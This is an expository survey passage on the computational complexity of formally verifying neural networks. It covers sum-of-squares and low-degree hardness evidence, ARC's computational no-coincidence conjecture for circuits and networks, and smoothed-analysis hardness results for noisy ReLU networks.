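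A proof that these plantings are undetectable would imply P ≠ NP, so researchers instead prove that particular families of algorithms fail. One family is the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of convex relaxations indexed by degree. Higher degrees give tighter bounds but take longer, about n^(O(D)) steps at degree D. *A Tight Degree 4 Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Kunisky and Bandeira, 2019) proves that degree 4 does not improve on the eigenvalue bound of 2.

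Potechin and Rajendran (2020), in *Machinery for Proving Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds on Certification Problems*, developed a general method for turning a planted distribution into a lower bound of this type. They also report that other researchers have extended the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick result to degree n^ε for some small ε > 0, where solving the relaxation takes far more than polynomial time, and proved degree-4 bounds for cuts of random regular graphs. These results don't depend on unproven assumptions, and they cover many verifiers based on convex relaxations, but not every efficient algorithm.

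The other kind of evidence concerns low-degree polynomials. Let Q be the typical distribution and P the planted one. For a polynomial f in the entries of the instance, compute

(mean of f under P − mean of f under Q) ÷ (standard deviation of f under Q).

For example, a polynomial of degree 3 in the entries of an adjacency matrix can count triangles, and if this ratio is large for it, the number of triangles reveals the planting. If the ratio stays small for every polynomial up to a degree somewhat above log n, researchers take this as a sign that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell P from Q. The hardness claim of Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein depends on this method.

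The method has known exceptions. Low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish random systems of linear equations over the numbers 0 and 1 that have a solution from those that don't, but Gaussian elimination can. A little noise in the equations makes elimination fail, so Samuel Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that the low-degree method is reliable for noisy problems with enough symmetry.

Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) refuted a strong form of this conjecture in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. They hide an error-correcting code in the planted instance. The instance's entries encode noisy values of a secret polynomial over a finite field, and no test of degree up to almost n can distinguish them from independent entries. When the instance is a symmetric matrix, a decoding algorithm detects the code in time n^(O(log n)), even with noise and with the rows and columns in random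 order. Under the conjecture, this would take nearly exponential time. For rectangular matrices, under the natural version of the symmetry condition, the algorithm takes polynomial time. The rectangular case is relevant to the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick result, whose proof starts from a detection problem on rectangular matrices.

The counterexample does not give a better certificate for cuts or for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick problem. Its planted instances contain a code designed to be decoded, whereas the hidden ±1 vector is random and has no such structure. Buhai and colleagues say that the method can still count as evidence of hardness. But low-degree calculations alone no longer justify a general rule. The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick conjecture is more credible because the sum-of-squares theorems are consistent with it.

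### What remains open for Gaussian ReLU networks

The cut network and the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick network have fixed hidden weights of 1 and −1. No published theorem appears to establish the radii or thresholds at which efficient verifiers can certify typical ReLU networks whose hidden weights are also Gaussian. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), which proves worst-case results on attacks and robust training, describes average-case proofs in this area as "still very difficult to obtain except in very specific cases".

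A result from learning theory suggests that certification is hard for very wide Gaussian networks. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression under Gaussian Marginals*, consider Gaussian vectors with labels +1 or −1. The labels either are independent coin flips or alternate in parallel stripes perpendicular to a secret direction. Telling these cases apart is infeasible if Learning with Errors, the problem of solving linear equations with small errors in modular arithmetic, takes nearly exponential time. Much of modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of this problem. In the striped case, some ReLU of the vector has correlation ε with the labels.

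Each vector can also be treated as the weights of a hidden unit, with its label as the sign of that unit's output weight. Coin-flip labels then give a random network like those of Bubeck and colleagues, except that all hidden units share an adjustable bias, which acts as one more input. Striped labels give a planted network. Its output is about ε√k at the input that corresponds to the correlated ReLU, because the k terms of the sum reinforce one another there. The random network's output is at most about 2√d for every input of length at most √d.

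For example, with d = 1,000, k = 4 × 10⁸ and ε = 0.01, the random network's output stays below about 63, while the planted network's reaches about 200. The singular-value certificate gives a bound of only about 20,000. The planted-instance argument implies that no efficient sound verifier could certify a threshold of 150 for more than a negligible share of the random networks, although almost all of them are safe. These numbers are only illustrative, because the hardness assumption is asymptotic.

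This translation is an inference from the learning result, and it concerns a property of the whole input ball. It does not settle whether an efficient verifier could certify the remaining 14% of networks at radius 0.1 around a single input. Planting also does not rule out that a typical safe network has a short certificate that is hard to find.

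## Short certificates for rare properties of random networks

Even if typical safe networks have short certificates, some safe instances have none unless NP equals coNP. The computational no-coincidence conjecture, which is about logical circuits, therefore uses a weaker standard than proof. Under the conjecture, every safe instance has a short explanation that a fast program accepts, but the program may also accept some unsafe instances. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated the conjecture in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The conjecture is a rare example of an average-case claim about verification with every quantifier written out.

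The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the decimal digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

### The conjecture

The circuits have 3n wires, each carrying one bit, and consist of reversible gates. A reversible gate maps three bits to three bits so that the input can be recovered from the output. A random circuit has n² layers. In each layer, the sampler randomly divides the wires into n groups of three and gives each group a gate chosen uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 reversible gates.

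The allowed inputs are the strings that end in n zeros, and the condition is that the output does not end in n zeros. A circuit is therefore safe if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time program V, which reads a circuit C and a string π, meets two requirements:

- For every safe circuit C, there is a string π of length polynomial in the size of C such that V accepts (C, π).
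- For 99% of random circuits C, there is no such string.

This settles all five choices needed to state an average-case claim. The only error V may make is to wrongly accept a circuit. The claim is worst-case over safe circuits, because V must accept every one of them, however contrived. It is average-case over random circuits, because V may wrongly accept up to 1% of them.

Small changes to the sampler can make the conjecture trivial. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if the other two are both 1. A reader pointed out in the forum discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always maps the all-zero input to the all-zero output. Every such circuit is unsafe, so a program that never accepts would meet both requirements. ARC discarded an earlier version about ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. Most deep random circuits of that kind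 compute constant functions, so always outputting 1 is no coincidence, and a program could check for it by trying a few inputs.

### How rare safe circuits are

Suppose that a random circuit behaved like a uniformly random permutation of the 2³ⁿ strings. There are 2²ⁿ allowed inputs, and each produces an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Treating these events as independent, the probability that none of them happens is

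(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

At n = 20, a circuit has 60 wires and 8,000 gates. The expected number of violations is 2²⁰, or about a million, and the probability that a circuit has none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. There are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of this size, so by this estimate none of them should be safe.

Yet safe circuits exist. In one, every gate in the first layer flips all three of its bits and all later gates leave their bits unchanged, so any input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n ones. The sampler picks exactly these gates with probability 40,320⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁴⁴, which is still far higher than the estimate allows. This circuit is safe for an obvious reason, and the conjecture amounts to the claim that every other safe circuit is also safe for some reason.

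The estimate e^(−2ⁿ) is heuristic, but a weaker bound can be proved for a closely related sampler, which draws circuits whose gates act on neighbouring wires. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such a circuit is deep enough, its outputs on any k different inputs have almost the same joint distribution as under a random permutation. For k = 2, this implies that the number of violations has a mean of about 2ⁿ and a variance of at most about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a circuit has no violations is at most about 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 20 this is about one in a million, well within the 1% that V may accept.

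### How an explanation differs from a proof

Deciding whether a reversible circuit is safe is coNP-hard. Given any circuit F with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves everything unchanged if F(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if F(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when F(x) = 1, so the new circuit is safe exactly when F never outputs 1. If V had to reject every unsafe circuit, the conjecture would therefore be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

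The 1% allowance makes V's task much easier, because V only has to detect that a circuit is unusual. Jacob Hilton of ARC suggests in the forum discussion that V could begin by counting the types of gate. For example, half of the 40,320 possible gates are even permutations, which are products of an even number of swaps. A random circuit with 8,000 gates has about 4,000 even ones, give or take 45. V could accept every circuit with more than 4,200 even gates without reading π, and less than 0.001% of random circuits would be accepted this way. The bit-flipping circuit has only even gates, so V would accept it.

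An accepted explanation is therefore not a certificate of safety. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no apparent pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits are allowed, and each leads to a violation with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Such a circuit is therefore safe with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept all the safe ones. If the only structure it can use is that the first n bits never change, it will also accept the unsafe 63%.

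The explanation also only has to exist. Suppose someone takes a circuit that is safe for an obvious reason and runs it through an obfuscator, a program that rewrites circuits to hide how they work. The original circuit and the obfuscator's random bits would still be a valid explanation, because V could rerun the obfuscator and check that the output matches the obfuscated circuit. But someone with only the obfuscated circuit may have no feasible way to find that explanation.

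### Evidence for and against

The conjecture is unlikely to be settled by proof. If NP equalled coNP, ordinary proofs of safety could serve as explanations and the conjecture would be true. Refuting it would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, as *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) points out. Alignment Research Center staff expect that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit is safe purely by chance. They still hope to find a specific program V that probably works.

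The experimental evidence comes from small reversible circuits. Neyman reports that when ARC sampled safe ones at random, the reason for their safety was immediately evident. This does not show that large safe circuits also have simple reasons. ARC also proved a similar statement about graphs. A random graph with three groups of n vertices, where vertices in different groups are connected with probability about 1/√n, typically has on the order of n^1.5 triangles. According to Hilton, every graph with substantially more than n^1.75 triangles has an explanation that a program can check in linear time, and random graphs almost never have one. ARC considered this setting too simple to be informative and moved on to circuits.

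ARC's researchers acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One way to test its plausibility is to derive stronger statements from it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* derives a stronger version of the 99% condition. If V accepts an unsafe circuit, the explanation and a violation together form a short certificate of the error, so recognising these false positives is an NP problem. Since recognising unsafe circuits is NP-complete, some reduction f turns a circuit C into a circuit f(C) that is unsafe exactly when C is a false positive. If C is safe, f(C) is also safe and has an explanation, so a stricter program can require explanations for both.

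If we assume without proof that each such round removes at least 10% of the remaining false positives, 88 rounds reduce the false-positive rate from 1% to less than one in a million. The running time remains polynomial, but if f squares the size of the circuit, each round doubles the exponent, so after 88 rounds it is about 3 × 10²⁶ times as large. The amplified conjecture is less implausible than it first appears because it permits explanations this large.

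### Activation functions and nearly independent outputs

A version of the conjecture for neural networks needs random networks that behave like random functions, but deep random ReLU networks tend to compute nearly constant functions. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) determines which activation functions avoid this problem.

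The random networks here have n units in every layer, independent Gaussian weights and no biases. Let σ be the activation function, and let ⟨·⟩ denote the mean over a standard Gaussian variable z. The squared coordinates of each input average 1. The weights have variance 1/n in the first layer and 1/(n⟨σ(z)²⟩) in later ones, which keeps the variance of each unit's preactivation at 1.

Now pass two different inputs through the same network, and let k be the correlation between the values that a unit receives for them. In the limit of infinite width these values are jointly Gaussian, so k alone determines the correlation one layer later:

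C(k) = ⟨σ(z₁)σ(z₂)⟩ / ⟨σ(z)²⟩,

where z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussians with correlation k.

Hermite polynomials turn C into a simple power series. The first few are He₀ = 1, He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1 and He₃ = z³ − 3z. The mean of Heᵢ(z₁)Heⱼ(z₂) is zero if i and j differ, and i! × kⁱ if they are equal. Writing σ as a sum of terms aᵢHeᵢ therefore gives

C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / ⟨σ(z)²⟩.

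The coefficients of this series are never negative, and they add up to 1 because two identical inputs stay identical.

The behaviour of deep networks depends on a₀, the mean of σ under the Gaussian. If a₀ is not zero, then C(0) is positive, so even uncorrelated inputs become correlated after one layer. If a₀ is zero, every remaining term of C(k) contains a power of k, and |kⁱ| is smaller than |k| for i ≥ 2 when |k| < 1. The correlation then shrinks at every layer, unless σ is linear, in which case only the term in k is present. Dunbar and Aaronson conclude that the outputs on different inputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and has mean zero.

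For ReLU, a₀ is the integral of z·e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) over positive z, which equals 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The mean of ReLU(z)² is ½, so C(0) = (1/2π)/(1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.318. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU sets a₀ to zero and leaves the other aᵢ unchanged, while the mean square falls to ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The two series begin

ReLU: C(k) ≈ 0.318 + 0.500k + 0.159k² + …

Shifted ReLU: C(k) ≈ 0.733k + 0.233k² + …

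For two inputs with an initial correlation of 0.5, repeated use of these maps gives:

| Number of times the map is applied | Correlation with ReLU | Correlation with shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The shift has this effect because a unit in the next layer multiplies the constant 1/√(2π) by each of its weights and adds up the results. The sum is random but the same for every input, so it acts like a random bias that moves all outputs in the same direction. If their biases are adjustable, shifted and unshifted networks can compute the same functions, since a bias can absorb the constant, but the probabilities of these functions differ. Tanh needs no shift because it is odd and so already has mean zero.

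### Width, depth and what is not proved

The networks must be deep enough to separate similar inputs. Two inputs with 1,000 coordinates of ±1 that differ in a single coordinate have correlation 0.998. With shifted ReLU, the gap between the correlation and 1 grows by a factor of at most 1.47 per layer, so reducing the correlation to 0.5 takes at least 15 layers. The required depth grows like log n for inputs with n coordinates.

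For most activation functions, the width must grow exponentially with the depth. In a network of finite width n, the outputs are only approximately Gaussian, with a correction of order 1/n. Dunbar and Aaronson want this correction to be as small as the remaining correlation, which decreases exponentially with depth. With shifted ReLU, 20 layers multiply a small correlation by about 0.002, which suggests a width of at least 500. For 40 layers, the corresponding minimum is about 240,000. These figures ignore constants and any growth of the correction with depth.

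The result depends on an approximation from *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a 2022 book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin. The approximation expands the output distribution in powers of 1/n and drops the terms of order 1/n², which Dunbar and Aaronson assume remain small. Their theorem also concerns a fixed set of inputs, whereas a no-coincidence conjecture involves exponentially many.

A dependence of order 1/n is also too large to prove that a property is rare. If each of n outputs is independently negative with probability ½, all of them are negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For two independent inputs, this happens on both with probability 4⁻ⁿ. At n = 20 that is about 10⁻¹², far smaller than an error of 1/20. Reversible circuits have exponentially small dependence, which is why the argument with Chebyshev's inequality works for them. Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge that networks may need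 exponential width to make the dependence that small.

### The conjecture for networks

Dunbar and Aaronson propose tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, hidden layers of width n and depth proportional to log n. The allowed inputs are all vectors with entries ±1, and a violation is an input that makes every output negative. As before, a polynomial-time program must accept some explanation for every safe network and reject every explanation for 99% of random networks.

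In this form the property is probably not rare enough. There are 2ⁿ allowed inputs, and each is a violation with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the estimate used for circuits gives a probability of about 1/e that a random network is safe. The program would then have to accept about 37% of random networks but also accept at most 1% of them, which is impossible. *Theory and AI Alignment* (Aaronson, 2025) gives a version with 2n input bits and n outputs. The expected number of violations is then 2ⁿ, and the estimated probability that a random network is safe is again e^(−2ⁿ).

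The activation function matters here. If a deep ReLU network without the shift has nearly the same outputs for every input, those outputs are all negative with probability only about 2⁻ⁿ. Almost every random network would then be safe, and no program could meet both requirements.

### What the answer would imply

ARC wants explanations of why trained networks behave as they do, in a form that algorithms can use even if humans cannot read it. One intended use is to estimate the probability of rare catastrophic outputs. Neyman writes that if the conjecture is false, ARC may lose faith that networks are explainable in this sense and change direction. Dunbar and Aaronson, who take no position on its truth, write that a proof would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. They also regard a refutation as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, but this goes too far,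 because a single unexplained safe circuit at each of infinitely many sizes can make a given program V fail, and such circuits could be extremely rare. Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture and suspects that the typical safe network is safe "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

The conjecture covers trained networks, since every safe network must have an explanation, but one objection is that random networks may reveal little about trained ones. Random networks only limit how often V may accept, and this limit is too weak to make the explanations informative. V could accept any network whose weights fail a statistical test for independent Gaussians, provided that fewer than 1% of random networks fail it. Most trained networks would probably fail such a test, so V would accept them whether or not they were safe. The Alignment Research Center concedes that explanations in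 the formal conjecture need not describe any real structure. A useful statement about trained networks would have to compare them with other trained networks.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moves in that direction in a newer work, *Competing with sampling* (2025), which describes a "matching sampling principle" for estimating a network's average output over random inputs. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs estimates this average with a squared error of about ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, an algorithm with a suitable explanation can do equally well in the same time by reasoning from the weights. In one version, a training program turns a random seed into a network, and a second program, which takes about as long, turns the same seed into an explanation. The error bound then holds on average over seeds, so the training program supplies the distribution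 over networks. The principle is not yet a mathematical conjecture because ARC has no formal definition of "reasoning from the weights".

The principle would not solve verification, because an accurate average can miss a single violation. So far, it has led to results mainly for random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives an algorithm for fully connected networks with Gaussian inputs. The algorithm passes means, covariances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer. Its guarantee holds on average over random weights as the width tends to infinity. For trained networks, ARC reported only partial progress in 2025, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights.

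As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture, for circuits or for networks. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case in which an explanation must account for unexpected behaviour. Winer also expects that finding such explanations will require watching the network during training, because the finished weights could be obfuscated.

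## Difficult networks with random noise added to their weights

Random weights have none of the structure that training creates, while the worst-case proofs use structure that training may never create. Smoothed analysis lies between the two. An adversary chooses the network, every weight then receives a small amount of independent Gaussian noise, and the running time is averaged over the noise alone. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced this approach in 2001 in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. For an algorithm with running time t, the smoothed running time at size n and noise level σ is

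max over networks N of size n of E[t(N + σZ)],

where Z contains an independent standard Gaussian for every weight. The algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if this quantity is at most polynomial in n and 1/σ. As σ approaches zero, it becomes the worst-case running time. When σ is very large, the noise swamps N and the result is an average over random weights.

A positive result for verification would remove the need to define a distribution over trained networks. An engineer could train a network in any way, add noise too small to affect its accuracy, and verify the noisy version in polynomial expected time.

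### Does hardness depend on exact alignments?

Spielman and Teng wanted to explain the speed of the simplex method, which solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner of the region of feasible solutions. In practice the number of moves grows roughly linearly with the size of the program, but for almost every major version of the method, some specially constructed programs require exponentially many moves. Spielman and Teng proved a bound proportional to σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶ for d variables, n constraints and noise of size σ. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) lowered it to about σ^(−1/2)·d^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4) and proved that the dependence on σ is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. If the noise becomes 100 times smaller, the new bound grows by a factor of 10 and the old one by 10⁶⁰. They write that the usual interpretation is that bad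 inputs depend on "very brittle small-scale structures".

Some difficult-looking networks are brittle when noise is added to their weights. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) considers a network of 3n + 4 neurons that computes a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth, so 64 neurons give about a million teeth. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 on the weights and biases removes most of this structure. The NP-complete networks of width 4 also look fragile. Bournez and colleagues store n truth values in a single number, and for n = 20 the numbers for two different assignments can differ by as little as 2 × 4⁻²⁰, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹². Later layers amplify small errors exponentially, so noise of any fixed size would probably scramble the digits.

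Noise makes some NP-hard problems easy and leaves others hard. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) proves that if each weight is uniformly random in an interval of length 1/φ, then on average at most n²φ + 1 sets are worth considering. For every other set, there is one that is lighter and at least as valuable, or more valuable and no heavier. With 100 items and intervals of length 0.001, the average is at most about 10⁷ of the 10³⁰ possible sets, and dynamic programming finds the best one in polynomial expected time.

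The travelling salesman problem, by contrast, is NP-hard even when every distance is 1 or 2. Changing each of the n distances on a tour by at most 1/(4n) changes the tour's length by at most ¼, so a longer tour cannot become shorter than the best one. An algorithm that ran in time polynomial in n and 1/σ would therefore solve the original problem in polynomial time. This argument does not apply to knapsack, because its hard instances need numbers with many digits. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is hard even with three different weight values, so it resembles the travelling salesman problem more than knapsack.

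That argument covers only noise that shrinks as the instance grows. Ruling out fast algorithms at a fixed noise level usually requires hardness of approximation. *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) explains that a solution to the noisy instance is an approximate solution to the original, so noise does not help if approximate solutions are intractable. The paper also proves, on a standard assumption, that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game remains intractable under constant noise, even though random games are usually easy. Easy random instances therefore do not guarantee that noisy worst-case instances are easy.

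### The noise model for verification

Soltanalian proved in July 2026 that verification stays hard at a fixed noise level. Each weight or bias q in the adversary's network becomes

q′ = clip(round(q + σZ)),

with an independent standard Gaussian Z for each q. The rounding is to a multiple of 2⁻ᴮ, where B is the number of bits in the longest number of the instance, so that a computer can store the result exactly. The clipping keeps every weight between −2 and 2. The input box and the output threshold do not change, and absent connections stay absent.

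By the theorem, if a sound and complete verifier had expected running time polynomial in the network's size, B and 1/σ for every base network, then NP would be contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves with error probability at most 1/3 on every input, and most complexity theorists believe that it does not contain NP. The same conclusion follows even if the verifier is only this fast at σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, on networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per hidden unit, and weights between −1 and 1 before noise is added.

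### Four ReLU units per clause

The proof starts from a 3-SAT formula with m clauses and represents each clause by four hidden units. Let a, b and c be the clause's three entries, each either an input x between 0 and 1 or its negation 1 − x. The clause adds

⅔[ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓)

to the output. The first three units reward entries that are close to 1. The fourth, the overflow unit, cancels the extra reward when more than one entry is true.

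| a, b, c | Reward from the first three units | Deduction by the overflow unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

A satisfied clause contributes exactly 1/3 and an unsatisfied one contributes nothing, as long as the inputs are 0 or 1. Fractional inputs never do better. To see this, let δ be the distance from an entry to the nearer of 0 and 1. The clause's contribution then simplifies to

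⅓·min(a + b + c, 1) − ⅓(δₐ + δ_b + δ_c),

which is never more than 1/3. Now round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with ½ going up. If the rounded assignment satisfies the clause, its contribution becomes 1/3, so it has not fallen. If the rounded assignment makes all three entries false, each entry was equal to its own δ before rounding. The contribution was then at most zero, and rounding makes it exactly zero. Since rounding does not lower any clause's contribution, some assignment of zeros and ones reaches the maximum over the whole box. The maximum output is therefore

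(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

### The margin grows with the network, and so does the noise

Ordinary 3-SAT would give too small a margin for fixed noise. If the best assignment leaves one clause unsatisfied, the maximum is only 1/3 below its value for a satisfiable formula, however large m is. The noise affects up to 14 weights and biases per clause, and the combined effect can exceed 1/3 once m is large. A reduction from ordinary 3-SAT would still rule out verifiers that run in time polynomial in 1/σ, because noise of about 1/(200m) is small enough to preserve the answer, but it would not rule out a verifier that is fast only at σ = 2⁻¹¹.

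Soltanalian therefore uses Johan Håstad's 2001 theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied, even when the formula is promised to be one or the other. The network's maximum output is m/3, or 20m/60, for a satisfiable formula, and at most (m − m/10)/3, or 18m/60, for the other kind. With the threshold at 19m/60, the network is unsafe in the first case and safe in the second, with a margin of m/60 on either side.

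The noise changes the answer only if it moves the output by at least m/60 somewhere in the box. To bound this movement, suppose one weight or bias changes by Δ.

- A change to a hidden unit's weight or bias alters the unit's input by at most |Δ|, because the network's inputs are at most 1. The ReLU does not enlarge the change, and the output weight is at most 2 after clipping, so the output moves by at most 2|Δ|.
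- A change to an output weight moves the output by |Δ| times the unit's activation, which is at most ½ for the first three units and ⅔ for the overflow unit.

These factors add up to about 22.2 per clause, and to at most 23m over the whole network. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has a mean absolute value of about 0.80σ, so at σ = 2⁻¹¹ the noise moves the output on average by at most 0.80 × 23m/2048, or about 0.009m. Soltanalian's generous allowance for rounding raises this bound to 0.015m, still below the margin of about 0.0167m.

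The deviations from this average are only of order √m because the noise terms are independent. A standard inequality for Gaussian variables shows that the probability that the answer changes is at most e^(−m/8). The construction repeats the formula 64 times with fresh variables so that m is at least 64, which keeps the answer unchanged with probability greater than 99.96%. At 800 clauses, the probability of a change is below 10⁻⁴³.

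### From a fast verifier to an algorithm for NP

Suppose a verifier has expected running time at most Q on every noisy network of this kind, where Q is polynomial in m. The following randomised algorithm then decides which kind of formula it is given. It builds the network, adds the noise and runs the verifier for at most 100Q steps. If the verifier returns "unsafe", the algorithm outputs "satisfiable", and otherwise it outputs "not satisfiable".

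The algorithm can fail in three ways. The noise changes the answer with probability at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1%, by Markov's inequality. Finally, a computer that can only toss coins has to approximate the Gaussian distribution, which Soltanalian shows how to do with an error of at most 1%. The total is about 2%, well below 1/3. Since distinguishing the two kinds of formula is NP-hard, every problem in NP would have such an algorithm.

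Soltanalian's proof needs only a timeout, so it also works under weaker definitions of speed. These include the definitions in *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (Bläser and Manthey, 2012), which extends Levin's definition of average polynomial time, and its equivalence to errorless heuristic schemes, to smoothed analysis. A verifier that answered within polynomial time on just 1% of the noisy copies of each network would be enough. The algorithm could add fresh noise 500 times, and the chance of getting no answer would then be less than 1%. For large m, the chance that any of the 500 copies has the wrong answer is negligible.

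None of this identifies a single distribution over networks that is hard on average. The assumption that BPP does not contain NP concerns the worst case, so it could hold even in Heuristica. Feige's conjecture about random 3-SAT would supply such a distribution if true. In a random formula with 300n clauses on n variables, almost certainly every assignment leaves more than a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied, so the noisy network is almost always safe. Anyone who knows the noise can also calculate whether it was small enough to preserve the answer. An efficient sound verifier that certified most of these networks would therefore refute the conjecture, as would one for Sälzer and Lange's networks without noise. This is an inference from the two results, and the distribution it gives does not involve training.

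### Numerical checks

Soltanalian tested the formula for the maximum on 18 random 3-SAT instances, with networks of 72 to 188 hidden units. Its results matched those of an independent optimiser to within 10⁻¹⁴. Further experiments measured how much noise could be added to the weights before the answers changed. They used two types of block, each with three inputs and 32 hidden units. The first contains all eight possible clauses on three variables, so every assignment leaves exactly one unsatisfied and the maximum is 7/3. The second replaces one clause to make the formula satisfiable, which raises the maximum to 8/3.

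A block is small enough to optimise exactly after noise is added. Its maximum lies at a point where three planes meet, each either a face of the box or a boundary where a hidden unit switches on. There are 8,436 ways to choose three such planes, and the program checks them all. A larger network sums the outputs of q independent blocks, with a margin of q/6 on each side of the threshold.

At noise level 0.042, the share of answers preserved rises from 0.695 for one block to 0.991 for 128 blocks, because the random changes partly cancel over many blocks while the margin keeps growing. This noise is 86 times the theorem's level of 2⁻¹¹, so the theorem's level is very cautious. At 0.063, however, the share does not approach 1, because the noise shifts the maximum in a consistent direction and additional blocks magnify the shift.

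Another experiment calculates the noise level at which the proof's bound guarantees the answer for half of the random draws. The table compares this level for networks whose margin is q/6 and networks whose margin stays at 1/6 because only one block can contain the unsatisfied clause.

| Number of blocks | Margin q/6 | Margin 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00115 | 0.00115 |
| 128 | 0.00113 | 0.0000085 |

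The tolerated noise stays almost constant when the margin grows and shrinks like 1/q when the margin is fixed. Soltanalian presents these results as checks on the proof's mechanism. They do not measure how hard the networks are to verify, and a verifier could settle each three-input block separately.

### Limits of the theorem

The base network is worst-case, so the theorem rules out only a guarantee that noise makes every network easy to verify. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not predict how long verifiers take on trained networks, and that polynomial-time algorithms remain possible for networks with few unstable neurons, a fixed number of inputs, a special architecture or margins that result from training. A theorem about noisy trained networks would therefore have to use some property of training.

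The choice of which weights receive noise also matters. In Soltanalian's networks, each hidden unit has at most three incoming connections. If noise also created the missing connections, making the layer fully connected, each hidden unit would have n noisy weights and the bound on the total effect would grow like n·m. The margin of m/60 would then be large enough only for noise below roughly 1/(400n). That still rules out verifiers whose running time is polynomial in n and 1/σ, but it leaves open whether fixed noise on every possible connection makes verification easy.

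### Weights that may lie anywhere in a small box

In Soltanalian's model, the verifier receives one noisy network and knows its weights exactly. The question is different when faulty memory, radiation or analog hardware may make the weights in use differ from the stored ones in unknown ways. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) lets each weight vary within an interval and asks whether some choice of weights and some allowed input together produce a bad output.

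This problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem in NP, and probably harder. This is true even for networks whose units compute the identity function. Such a network is a linear function when its weights are known, so linear programming can verify it in polynomial time. When the weights are unknown, the constraints multiply them by unknown activations and are no longer linear.

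Wurm's reduction encodes equations of the forms a + b = c and ab = 1, with every unknown between ½ and 2. The network's only input is fixed at 1, so a unit connected to it by a weight a has the value a. For the equation ab = 1, another weight w appears on two connections, one from the input, which produces w, and one from the unit with value a, which produces wa. The output is bad only if w = b and wa = 1, which together give ab = 1.

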